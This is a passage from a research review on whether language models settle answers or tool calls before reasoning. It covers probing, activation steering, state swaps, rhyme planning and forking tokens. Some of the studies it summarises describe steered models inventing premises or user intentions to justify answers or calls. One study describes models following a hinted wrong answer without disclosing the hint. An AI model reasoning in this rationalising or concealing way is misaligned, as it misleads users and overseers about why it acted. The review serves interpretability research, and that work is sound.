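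On MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, by contrast, a probe could read some information about the answer early in the reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe this information as a vague gist rather than a plan, because on almost every task the early readout was less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave immediately, without reasoning. An imperfect probe could also explain the lower accuracy. A model can often recognize the answer to a knowledge question, but it has to compute a parity step by step. DecisionDepth is closer to Parity, which may be why its answers became readable so late.

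The late rise on Parity could partly reflect the words the model is about to write, since a model that has counted the last digit is about to state the result. But the models did little better than guessing on Parity without written reasoning, which also supports the conclusion that the answer wasn't available earlier.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far ahead a probe could predict the words themselves from hidden states. In the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined further ahead. It declined less on tasks with formulaic reasoning. Standard refusals are formulaic too, so a probe may be able to predict several words of an apology from the hidden state at the end of a prompt.

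The length of the reasoning was hard to predict on most tasks. Parity was an exception because a longer string takes longer to count, so the length of the string in the prompt indicates the length of the reasoning.

### Changing the next mention

Han and colleagues tried to find out whether the signals they had read also affect what the model writes. They steered the hidden states in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. To check the method, they steered just before the model stated its answer, where a working method should have been able to change that answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases. Steering at positions before wrong candidates changed the next token in only 20 of 400 cases. Because the method had failed its check, they drew no conclusion about causes. Cox and colleagues did change answers by steering, but they used different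 directions and tasks.

In a second, exploratory experiment, they replaced whole hidden states. When Qwen3.5-4B was about to write one candidate's name, such as "Ben", they replaced its layer-20 state with the one from just before it wrote another candidate's name, such as "Dan", elsewhere in the same response. The model then named the second candidate next in 70.0 percent of 397 cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement state came from a random position in the same response. When the state came from just before another mention of the original candidate, the model still named that candidate 98.2 percent of the time. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

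The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of the responses with a swapped state, compared with 0.3 percent of those left alone. This fits the idea that the next mention and the final answer can differ, but the experiment is less informative than it looks. A complete state from just before a word must contain nearly everything the model needs to write that word, so it isn't surprising that the swap often changed the next mention. The rules of the puzzle also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still work out the right answer after writing one altered name.

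## Whether the state before generation causes the outcome

Even if a probe reads the final outcome, and not just the prompt or the next words, the model may never use what the probe reads. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) mentions a probe that could read an intermediate value of a calculation at the last token of the prompt, although the model's answer didn't use the state at that token. To find out whether a state helps cause an outcome, researchers have to change the state. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose two studies argue most directly for early decisions, both tried to do this.

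### Yes/no answers before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested five small models, three from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Gemma 2, on four kinds of yes/no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a description, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The model then reasoned briefly and chose A or B. The researchers randomized which letter meant yes, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting a letter.

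Their probe, introduced earlier, uses the difference $w$ between the average prompt-final states before yes and no answers, $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$. A new prompt with state $h$ gets the score $s$:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The researchers calculated the AUROC at every layer and reported the highest, which slightly overstates the probe's performance. They also measured how often answers changed when they removed the reasoning or replaced it with misleading reasoning. In the table, the accuracies are averages over the five models and the other columns give the range across them.

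| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% / 80% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 86% / 86% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72% / 82% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% / 78% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

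On the anachronism questions, the probe seems to predict the model's own answer rather than the correct one. Gemma 2 2B answered about 77 percent of these questions correctly. If half the correct answers are yes, a probe that detected only the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of at most about 0.84. The probe's AUROC was 0.997, so it predicted most of the model's mistakes too, unless many of them were responses with no readable answer.

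Answers to the logical deduction questions were harder to predict. Cox and colleagues suggest that models work these answers out during the reasoning, which would also explain why reasoning makes them more accurate. This fits the differences between tasks fairly well, but not the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, with accuracy rising from 65 to 90 percent, yet its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict, perhaps because a model that reasons badly gives erratic answers.

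The researchers took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. The researchers treat this as direct evidence that the answer forms before the reasoning. But the model processes the prompt again, through attention, when it reaches the answer, so it could work out the answer then. The test shows that these models often didn't need the reasoning, but it doesn't show when they found the answer.

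Two of the results suggest that a probe's ability to predict an answer is different from the model's ability to give that answer without reasoning. On logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed few answers, even though the probes had trouble predicting them. With Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 52 percent of the answers. The probe could usually predict the answer that Gemma would reach by reasoning, but Gemma often gave a different one if it had to answer immediately.

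For the misleading version, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own reasoning to imply the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, the edited reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an answer early but hold it "defeasibly", meaning contrary reasoning can override it.

### Pushing the answer the other way

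The researchers then steered the models along $w$ as the models wrote their responses. They took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, with multipliers from 2 to 20. They compared the results with those of random pushes of the same size.

For every model and task, pushing along $w$ changed more answers than pushing in a random direction. The random pushes also had a considerable effect, which generally levelled off at about half the answers changed, as we'd expect if the pushes had reduced the model to guessing. The difference between the two kinds of push was clearest in the largest model of each family, mainly because random pushes affected those models less.

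Cox and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to examine the reasoning that led to the new, wrong answers. Some of it contained invented premises. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence seem plausible. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

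The paper uses these two patterns to answer its critics. One objection is that a hard push merely damages the model's ability to reason. The paper replies that a damaged model would be unlikely to invent the one false fact needed to support its conclusion. Another objection is that the push changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer. In reply, the paper cites the limes response, which gave the wrong answer even though its reasoning supported the right one.

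Both replies have some merit, but most of the responses may not fit either pattern. In a random sample of 200 used to check GPT-5-mini's consistency, it classified 47 as having invented premises with a valid conclusion, 40 as having true premises with an invalid conclusion, and 108, or 54 percent, as having both invented premises and an invalid conclusion. Those 108 look more like damaged reasoning than like arguments built to support a fixed answer.

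The limes response also has a simpler explanation. The researchers were still adding the vector when the model wrote its final answer, so the vector could have changed the answer directly, regardless of what came before. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say that stopping the steering before the answer would help to separate the two explanations. They take no position on whether steering alters a mechanism of early commitment.

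They also passed the direction through the models' output step to see what it represents. The words that scored highly included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. They therefore suggest that the probe detects a general concept such as "implausible", and that this can reasonably be called the pre-committed answer if an observer could infer the answer from it. This is a weak sense of commitment, because someone who reads that a soldier at Iwo Jima spoke into his iPhone notices at once that this is impossible but may not yet have decided what to say.

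All five models are ordinary chat models without special training to reason at length. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes did much worse except on anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. The researchers speculate that reasoning models' answers depend more on the written reasoning.

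### Tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues succeeded in steering reasoning models. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests, When2Call and a set they built from BFCL, a public test of tool use. Their probes predicted whether the model would call a tool from its state before the first word of reasoning. The AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

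Probes trained on states about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning did worse, and the score recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The researchers suggest that reasoning introduces some uncertainty. But the dip doesn't show that the model reconsidered, because a state in the middle of a sentence may have less to do with the tool call, and the model can still access the prompt-final state through the cache.

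The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80 percent of the time. Since the late prediction was almost always right, the early one was wrong in up to a fifth of cases. The BFCL set combines requests that no available tool can handle with simple requests that a tool can, so the probe may also succeed partly by detecting whether a suitable tool is available.

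The researchers averaged the model's pre-reasoning states separately for responses with and without a call, then steered with the difference between the two averages. They applied it throughout the prompt and the response, using 100 requests held out of the training data for each direction. The table gives the percentage of outcomes that changed at each of three steering strengths, with reasoning switched on.

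| Model and test | Multipliers | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10 / 26 / 49 | 16 / 38 / 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 6 / 12 / 26 | 11 / 32 / 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10 / 9 / 11 | 3 / 13 / 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 / 20 / 30 | 9 / 27 / 58 | 29 / 52 / 79 |

As a control, the researchers pushed the models along a direction from an unrelated true/false task, with states of similar size. This changed none of the outcomes, so the tool-call direction wasn't just disrupting the models. If they sampled these responses rather than using greedy decoding, the lack of changes also suggests that the outcomes were very stable from run to run.

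When asked to "play baby Shark", Qwen3-4B called the volume control under the strongest steering. It still wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then wrote that the user might be asking to play the song with it, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the normal and steered responses, and agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to justify the call, and in the other 5 it had dismissed an obvious obstacle.

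The reasoning looked different when steering prevented a call. One user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe predicted a call with probability 0.9992. The steered model reasoned at length about whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked for more information. Of the 39 prevented calls in GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL that the judges classified alike, 24 involved reasoning that first favoured one action and then changed direction. It is hard to describe these models as justifying a choice they had already made, because the choice seems to change during the reasoning.

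Steering was also more effective when the model reasoned. At the strongest setting on When2Call, it induced calls in 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's responses with reasoning and 29 percent without. It prevented calls in 49 percent with reasoning and 18 percent without. We wouldn't expect such a large difference if the reasoning only justified a decision that steering had already changed. More reasoning gives steering more tokens to act on, and each altered sentence influences the next.

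Many outcomes didn't change under steering. When a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model wrote more than three times as much reasoning as it had without steering, then made the same call. Esakkiraja and colleagues think some early decisions may be too strong for extra reasoning to change. This resistance to steering is a little like the way an intention persists, but it may only reflect how likely the outcome already was, since steering tends to succeed less often when the outcome is less uncertain.

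Ri and colleagues make a related argument about refusals without relying on steering. They compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning didn't consistently make them better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made three of the models more likely to comply with requests in general, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. They conclude that the reasoning is largely "post-hoc rationalization". But if switching reasoning on makes a model comply more often, the reasoning has affected the outcome, even if it hasn't improved the model's judgement.

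### What a successful push can prove

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, describes steering as "a causality test for probes". In the baby Shark experiment, steering the model along the tool-call direction was enough to produce a call, which supports a causal claim. But the claim that the model had already decided concerns what its own state did without steering.

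One problem is that the steering was strong. The steering vector is the difference between two averages, so a multiplier of 1 would turn an average no-call state into an average call state. The tool-call experiments used multipliers from 4 to 30, and Cox and colleagues started at 2. Steering this strong can change the model's behaviour without showing what determines that behaviour when there is no steering.

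Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with natural differences between hidden states. They gave models examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. A steering vector could still get the models to perform the task. The researchers then measured how much the hidden state at the last token differs between shuffled and correct examples. The vector was 77 times as large as this natural difference in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. When they reduced the vector to the size of the natural difference, it had little effect.

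The researchers chose one task for each model because steering worked well on it, so the ratios may not be typical. But the result shows that a steering vector can reliably change behaviour without recreating the state that normally produces that behaviour.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of more convincing evidence. They trained models to read a list of moves in an abstract puzzle and write down the position after each one. They then altered a model's internal representation of one position without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered position in 80 percent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another. Edits of similar complexity in random directions had this effect about 2 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was using the altered representation as a position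 rather than just being pushed towards a particular answer.

The timing of the steering also matters. Cox and colleagues steered the model only after the prompt, so a probe would have given the state at the end of the prompt the same score as in the normal run. The model still often gave the opposite answer, so that state alone did not determine the answer.

If steering changes the outcome, that doesn't rule out an earlier decision, because force can stop any decision from being carried out. The traveller with the booked flight has still decided to go, even if somebody locks her in her hotel room. But the change isn't evidence of a decision either. At most, it shows that the direction is relevant to the outcome and that the outcome was still reversible when the steering was applied.

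### Changing only the prompt-final state

A cleaner test uses two prompts that differ only in the tools they offer. The model nearly always calls a tool when given the first prompt and almost never does when given the second. We run both and save the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, at every layer. Then we run the first prompt again, replace its states at that one position with the second prompt's, and generate a hundred responses.

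If the model rarely makes a call after the substitution, its calls depended on the original state at the end of the prompt. If it still nearly always makes one, it must be getting the information from somewhere else, most likely by attending to the list of tools again. Substituting a state from a third prompt that also leads to a call would serve as a control, because it shouldn't change the outcome.

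The swap has to cover every layer. Shih and colleagues found that replacing the last token's state at a single layer had less than 2 percent of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones, probably because later layers can attend to the original prompt again. The researcher should also supply the same first few words in each condition, so that the swap can't change the outcome by changing how the response starts.

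Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues ran this test. Han and colleagues swapped natural states, but within the reasoning. The experiments closest to the cleaner test come from research on how models write rhymes.

### Rhymes

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found parts of the hidden state that represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed these parts, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one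 closed model.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on rhyming couplets. A typical first line ends with "fright", so the second should end with a word such as "night". In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word much better from the state at the line break than from the state at the first word of the second line. Judging by the probes alone, all three models seem to choose a rhyme before they start the second line.

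They then replaced the state at the line break with the one from a couplet whose first line ended in "fear". The prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, so the swap couldn't work just by changing how the line began. The next table gives the percentage of completions that rhymed with the other couplet after a swap at every layer.

| Model | State swapped at the line break | State swapped at the last word of line one |
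|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

In the other 11 models, the swap at the line break redirected at most 7 percent of completions. So Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have information about the rhyme at the line break but hardly use it. Instead, they use the earlier word "fright" when they generate the rhyme. Tool calls could work the same way. A state at the end of the prompt could predict the call even though the model computes the call later, from the request and the tool list.

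The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, with 20 samples each, but Ma and Rui got the same result when they steered the three largest models. Maar and colleagues found something similar when they steered 23 models at a single token, with a multiplier of just 1.5. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

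Even in Gemma-3-27B, the state at the line break may not contain a choice. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which copy information from the last word of the first line. The prompt had therefore already determined the sound of the rhyme. Choosing between words with the same sound, such as "night" and "light", would be more like a decision, but the swap tested only whether the sound changed.

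### Plans that shape the words before them

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to read a future word from a hidden state isn't enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable, and it plans nothing. They say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

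- It causes the model to write that word or concept later on.
- It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and that representation may lead it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would have written "is" in between anyway, so the second condition fails. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly says that planning for a future token should affect the tokens in between.

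In their simplest test, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an", although "a" is far more common. Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it should. Features representing the future word were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made the model less likely to write "an", and amplifying them in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely. In this simple test, then, features representing a future word influenced the word before it.

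The same models did less well on couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the larger models. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did, so there was little sign of preparation. Maar and colleagues found more evidence of it when they removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models filled in the right rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had prepared for it. The two tests measure preparation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies found stronger signs of planning in larger models.

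By this standard, the invented premises are some of the best evidence for early decision. When a steered model writes that Messi is a basketball player and then judges a sentence about him plausible, the false premise supports the answer that follows. But the researchers were also steering the model towards "plausible" while it wrote the premise, so the steering might have influenced each word as it was written, without the model having decided on an answer. To rule this out, they would have to steer only at the end of the prompt and see whether the model still wrote the false premise.

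Maar and colleagues did something similar with short questions. They steered at a single token at the end of a question, for example away from the answer "eye" and towards "heart". In all 23 models, such steering changed both the noun and the article before it. This result comes closer than either main study to showing that a state at the end of the prompt can cause an outcome and shape the words leading to it. But the article and its noun are usually adjacent, while Qwen3-4B often wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before calling a tool or declining to.

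## How later tokens change a predicted outcome

Over several hundred tokens of reasoning, a response has many chances to end differently from what a probe predicted. To find out where that happens, researchers resample from partial responses as well as from the prompt. Let $p_t$ be the probability of an outcome given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens of a response, so that $p_0$ is its probability at the end of the prompt. The probability before a token is a weighted average of the probabilities after it:

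$$p_t = \sum_w \pi_t(w)\,p_{t+1}(w)$$

Here $\pi_t(w)$ is the probability that the decoder picks token $w$ next, and $p_{t+1}(w)$ is the probability of the outcome once $w$ has been picked. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.8 or "but" with probability 0.2, and that a tool call is certain after "so" and has probability 0.5 after "but". Before this token is picked, the probability of a call is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If there are several possible outcomes, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, each has its own $p_t$, and these probabilities together form the outcome distribution at that point.

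### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to find forking tokens, which are single tokens whose replacement by another probable token greatly changes the outcome distribution. They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each.

For each question, the researchers recorded one response and went through it token by token. At each position they tried every token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers, which they weighted by the token probabilities, as in the formula above. Analysing one response took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

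To test for sudden changes, the researchers measured how far the distribution at each token had moved from the distribution at the start. They then fitted straight-line segments to these distances, and counted a response as having a sudden change if having at least one break between segments was more than nine times as probable as having none.

| Task | Responses with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
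| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Factual questions with several steps (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% |
| School maths (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 0% |

One HotpotQA question concerned a film and an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely one until token 34, where the response named the actress as Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Almost all the probability then shifted to Mia Sara. If the token had been "Robin" instead of "Mia", the distribution over answers would have been completely different. The response was generated by greedy decoding, which therefore led to an answer that had not been the most likely one under sampling.

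Some forking tokens look trivial. In a maths question about electricity, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption", but $504 if it wrote "by".

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they are going to say, whereas language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". Someone who says "Billy woke up in a hole" when she meant "hotel" is unlikely to change her story to fit the mistake, but a language model might. This fits the film question, where the response went on to put Mia Sara in a film she had not appeared in. It fits the other responses less well, because in most of those without a sudden change, one answer remained likely throughout, which could happen with or without a plan. None of the tasks involved refusing a request or calling a tool, and those outcomes may be settled sooner.

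Thirty continuations also give a noisy estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.09, so the estimate will vary from token to token even if nothing has changed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations for each alternative token, on 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. Estimates from separate sets of samples differed by almost exactly the amount expected from chance. With more samples, the curves of estimates became smooth apart from a few sharp forks. This suggests that only a few tokens greatly affect the answer and most barely affect it, at least on short multiple-choice problems.

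A model can be uncertain about the next token even when the choice doesn't affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", which a method based only on uncertainty would flag even though the meaning is the same. Researchers have to generate the continuations to find out whether the choice changes the outcome.

### The word "loss"

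Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for signs of these changes in hidden states. They asked Llama-3.2-3B for the percentage profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10 percent profit. The book must have cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3 percent profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss as follows". At the word "loss", token 114, the distribution moved sharply from "3% profit" to "3% loss", which was the model's eventual answer.

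The researchers then tried to steer the model back to "3% profit". Their steering vector was again a difference of averages, this time between 500 responses that ended in this answer and 500 that didn't. For each token of the recorded response, they sampled ten continuations while adding the vector to the hidden state at that token and every later one. They measured success by how much more often the model answered "3% profit" than without steering. Success was fairly high when steering started before the word "loss" and dropped to almost zero when it started at that word.

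Across the tokens of this response, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the unsteered probability of "3% profit", both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation averaged 0.64 over the four questions in the steering experiment. Zur and colleagues chose these questions because the model was unsure, giving its most common answer in only four to six of ten samples. They conclude that steering works best when a model "has not yet committed" to an answer.

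The correlation is weak support for that as a general rule. Both quantities were high before token 114 and low after it, so a single drop could account for much of the correlation, and neighbouring tokens aren't independent observations. The drop could also have a simple explanation, which is that once "loss" appears in the text as the quantity being calculated, a push towards "profit" has to overcome it. The word could produce this kind of resistance without any intention to give that answer.

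In a second experiment, on ten AQuA questions, Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the whole outcome distribution from the hidden state at each token. To control for what any capable model could infer from the text, they also trained probes on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states as it processed the same text.

At layer 8, the probe trained on Llama's own states had an error of 0.11, and the one trained on Gemma's had an error of 0.19. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, so Gemma's states gave about nine-tenths of the improvement that Llama's did. The remaining gap may reflect something specific to how Llama will continue, or Gemma may encode the text less well. The researchers tested the probes on held-out tokens, not held-out questions, so both probes could have benefited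 from being trained on nearby tokens.

### Why a 0.9 prediction should sometimes fail

The weighted average at the start of this discussion has a useful consequence. When the model samples its own next token, the outcome probability may go up or down, but its expected value stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = p_t$$

In the tool example, the probability rises from 0.9 to 1 four times in five and falls to 0.5 one time in five, so the average is still 0.9. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if the expected next value, given the values so far, always equals the current one. *Just on Time* (2026) uses this property in a proof about diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order.

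By the end of the response, the outcome has either occurred or not, so the final probability is 1 or 0. Its average over many responses must still equal $p_0$. If $p_0$ is 0.9, one response in ten will end without the predicted outcome. These exceptions don't make the prediction wrong, and they can occur without the model reversing an earlier decision.

The same property limits how often a confident prediction can come into doubt. Suppose we sample 1,000 responses to a prompt with a $p_0$ of 0.95. About 50 will end without the predicted outcome. Now take every response whose probability falls to 0.5 or below at some point. From that point, each has at least an even chance of ending without the outcome. If there were more than 100 such responses, we would expect more than 50 failures among them alone, which is more than the total. So at most 10 percent of responses can ever fall that low.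 At least 5 percent must, because every failure ends at 0. For any level $b$ below $p_0$,

$$\Pr\left(\min_t p_t \le b\right) \le \frac{1-p_0}{1-b}$$

| Probability at the end of the prompt | Chance of ever falling to 0.5 or below | Chance of ever falling to 0.2 or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | at most 2% | at most 1.25% |
| 0.95 | at most 10% | at most 6.25% |
| 0.90 | at most 20% | at most 12.5% |
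| 0.80 | at most 40% | at most 25% |

The bound applies to the true probability under fixed decoder settings. A probe's estimate can violate it through error, and a resampling estimate through noise. The bound also doesn't apply along a greedy response, because greedy decoding involves no random draws. In the film question, the greedy token was the one that shifted the distribution away from Robin Tunney.

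The weighted average also limits how much a single token can change the outcome probability. Choosing a token with probability $q$ can lower it by at most $1-q$, so a token that the model was 99 percent likely to write can lower it by at most 0.01.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 continuations after every token in seven models' solutions to maths problems. They looked for tokens at which the chance of a correct answer dropped sharply, requiring an estimated drop of at least 0.18. Of the tokens they found, 48 percent for Qwen3-8B and 22 percent for Llama-3.1-8B had a probability above 99 percent. A token that probable can barely change the chance of a correct answer, so those drops are almost certainly sampling noise. When the true chance of success is 0.5, noise alone would trigger the test about once every 300 tokens.

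Many of the other drops were real. Ko and colleagues cut incorrect solutions just before or just after the first such token and sampled new continuations. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60 percent of the time when it continued from just before the token and 23 percent of the time when it continued from just after it.

Selecting responses by how they end also changes the average predicted probability. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that, among responses that end correctly, the average probability of success never falls from one token to the next. They relate this to the idea that reasoning accumulates evidence, but the rise would appear even if every change in probability were due to chance. In the tool example, the overall average stays at 0.9 after the next token, but it is 0.94 among responses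 that end in a call and 0.5 among those that don't. Schurger's explanation of the readiness potential depends on the same kind of selection.

### Random draws

A prediction fails most simply when the decoder draws a token that leads to the less likely outcome. In a physics question from the forking study, the model was about to state an acceleration. The next token was "9" with probability 0.54, which led to 9.8, and "8" with probability 0.29. Under sampling, the value the model gave would depend in large part on chance.

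A failure of this kind is compatible with an earlier claim that the model had a tendency, and it's the reason one prompt can produce mixed outcomes. It counts against a claim that the outcome was settled, though we'd expect one failure in a hundred responses if $p_0$ were 0.99. It also gives some reason to doubt that the model had an intention, since a model with an intention should correct a slip instead of following it.

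Models sometimes correct their mistakes. In one solution by Qwen3-4B to a competition problem, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Then the model wrote "But wait", began to correct its arithmetic, and the estimate rose to 0.80. Of the 358 solutions in which Ko and colleagues detected at least one sharp drop, 32 percent still ended with the right answer.

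But recovery alone isn't evidence of an intention. If the chance of success is 0.16, about 16 in every 100 continuations will succeed, whatever the mechanism. That figure already includes continuations in which the model notices a mistake and recovers.

### Reasoning that finds something new

A prediction can also fail because the model, while reasoning, works out something that its state at the end of the prompt did not contain. Bachmann and colleagues describe an attempt by Qwen2.5-7B at a competition problem about a box. The model's chance of success fell when it tried a standard inequality that doesn't give the exact minimum. The chance rose when the model worked out that two of the sides must be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. It jumped a final time at a simple arithmetic step that the model often gets wrong.

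When the model finds such a step only some of the time, $p_t$ rises in the responses where it does and falls in the others. The expected value of $p_t$ still stays constant, because $p_0$ already accounts for how often the model will find the step.

If the model finds the step nearly every time, the outcome probability $p_t$ hardly changes. A model that can count reliably is likely from the start to answer a parity question correctly, even though no probe can read the answer yet. Only the probe's output changes much during the reasoning. So if a probe predicts "yes" and the reasoning leads to "no" in 98 of 100 samples, the outcome probability of "yes" was about 0.02 from the start. The probe may have detected a first impression or just been wrong.

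In this case, an earlier claim that the model had decided on "yes" is hard to defend if it refers to the final answer. The model may still have had a provisional answer and then abandoned it. One way to check is to cut off the reasoning at the start and make the model answer at once. If this forced answer is usually "yes", the model had a provisional answer to abandon. If it is "yes" only about half the time, the reasoning produced the final answer instead of replacing an earlier one.

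Information in the prompt can also affect the answer gradually. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 responses, one per question, that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the same model the opening sentences of each response, without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

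The researchers conclude that the hint nudges the reasoning at many points, which doesn't fit well with a decision made before the first word. Some of the rise may come from selection, since they chose responses that ended in the hinted answer. But the experiment shows that a bias from the prompt can build up in the text and influence the model even after the hint is removed.

### Text from outside

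The expected probability of an outcome is guaranteed to stay constant only if the model draws each next token from its own distribution. A tool result, a user message or an edit to the reasoning doesn't come from that distribution, so it can move the probability in the same direction every time. Suppose a model is booking a restaurant table, and resampling with a simulated tool that always works gives a 0.99 probability that it will complete the booking. Under the bound, that probability will fall to 0.5 or below in at most 2 percent of responses. But if the real restaurant is closed on Mondays, the probability may fall to nearly zero every Monday.

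We could restore the guarantee by including tools and users in the sampling, with realistic probabilities for their responses. The result would then describe the model together with its surroundings. No hidden state at the end of the prompt could contain the restaurant's reply.

If later text changes the predicted outcome, that is little evidence about whether the model had decided. A traveller who cancels her flight because a friend has fallen ill had still decided to go. It matters whether the new text gave a good reason to reconsider. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) describes a test in which a conversation already contains the model's answer to a factual question, such as the name of a film's director. The user then cites a source that gives a different name, which might lead a sensible person to change her answer too.

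*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes a test in which a model answered a question and then received opposing advice from another language model. The model switched less often when it had been more confident at first. When the researchers hid the first answer from the model and the adviser was more than 70 percent accurate, the model switched nearly every time. It seems to have weighed the evidence again, which fits Davidson's "interim report" better than Bratman's view of intention.

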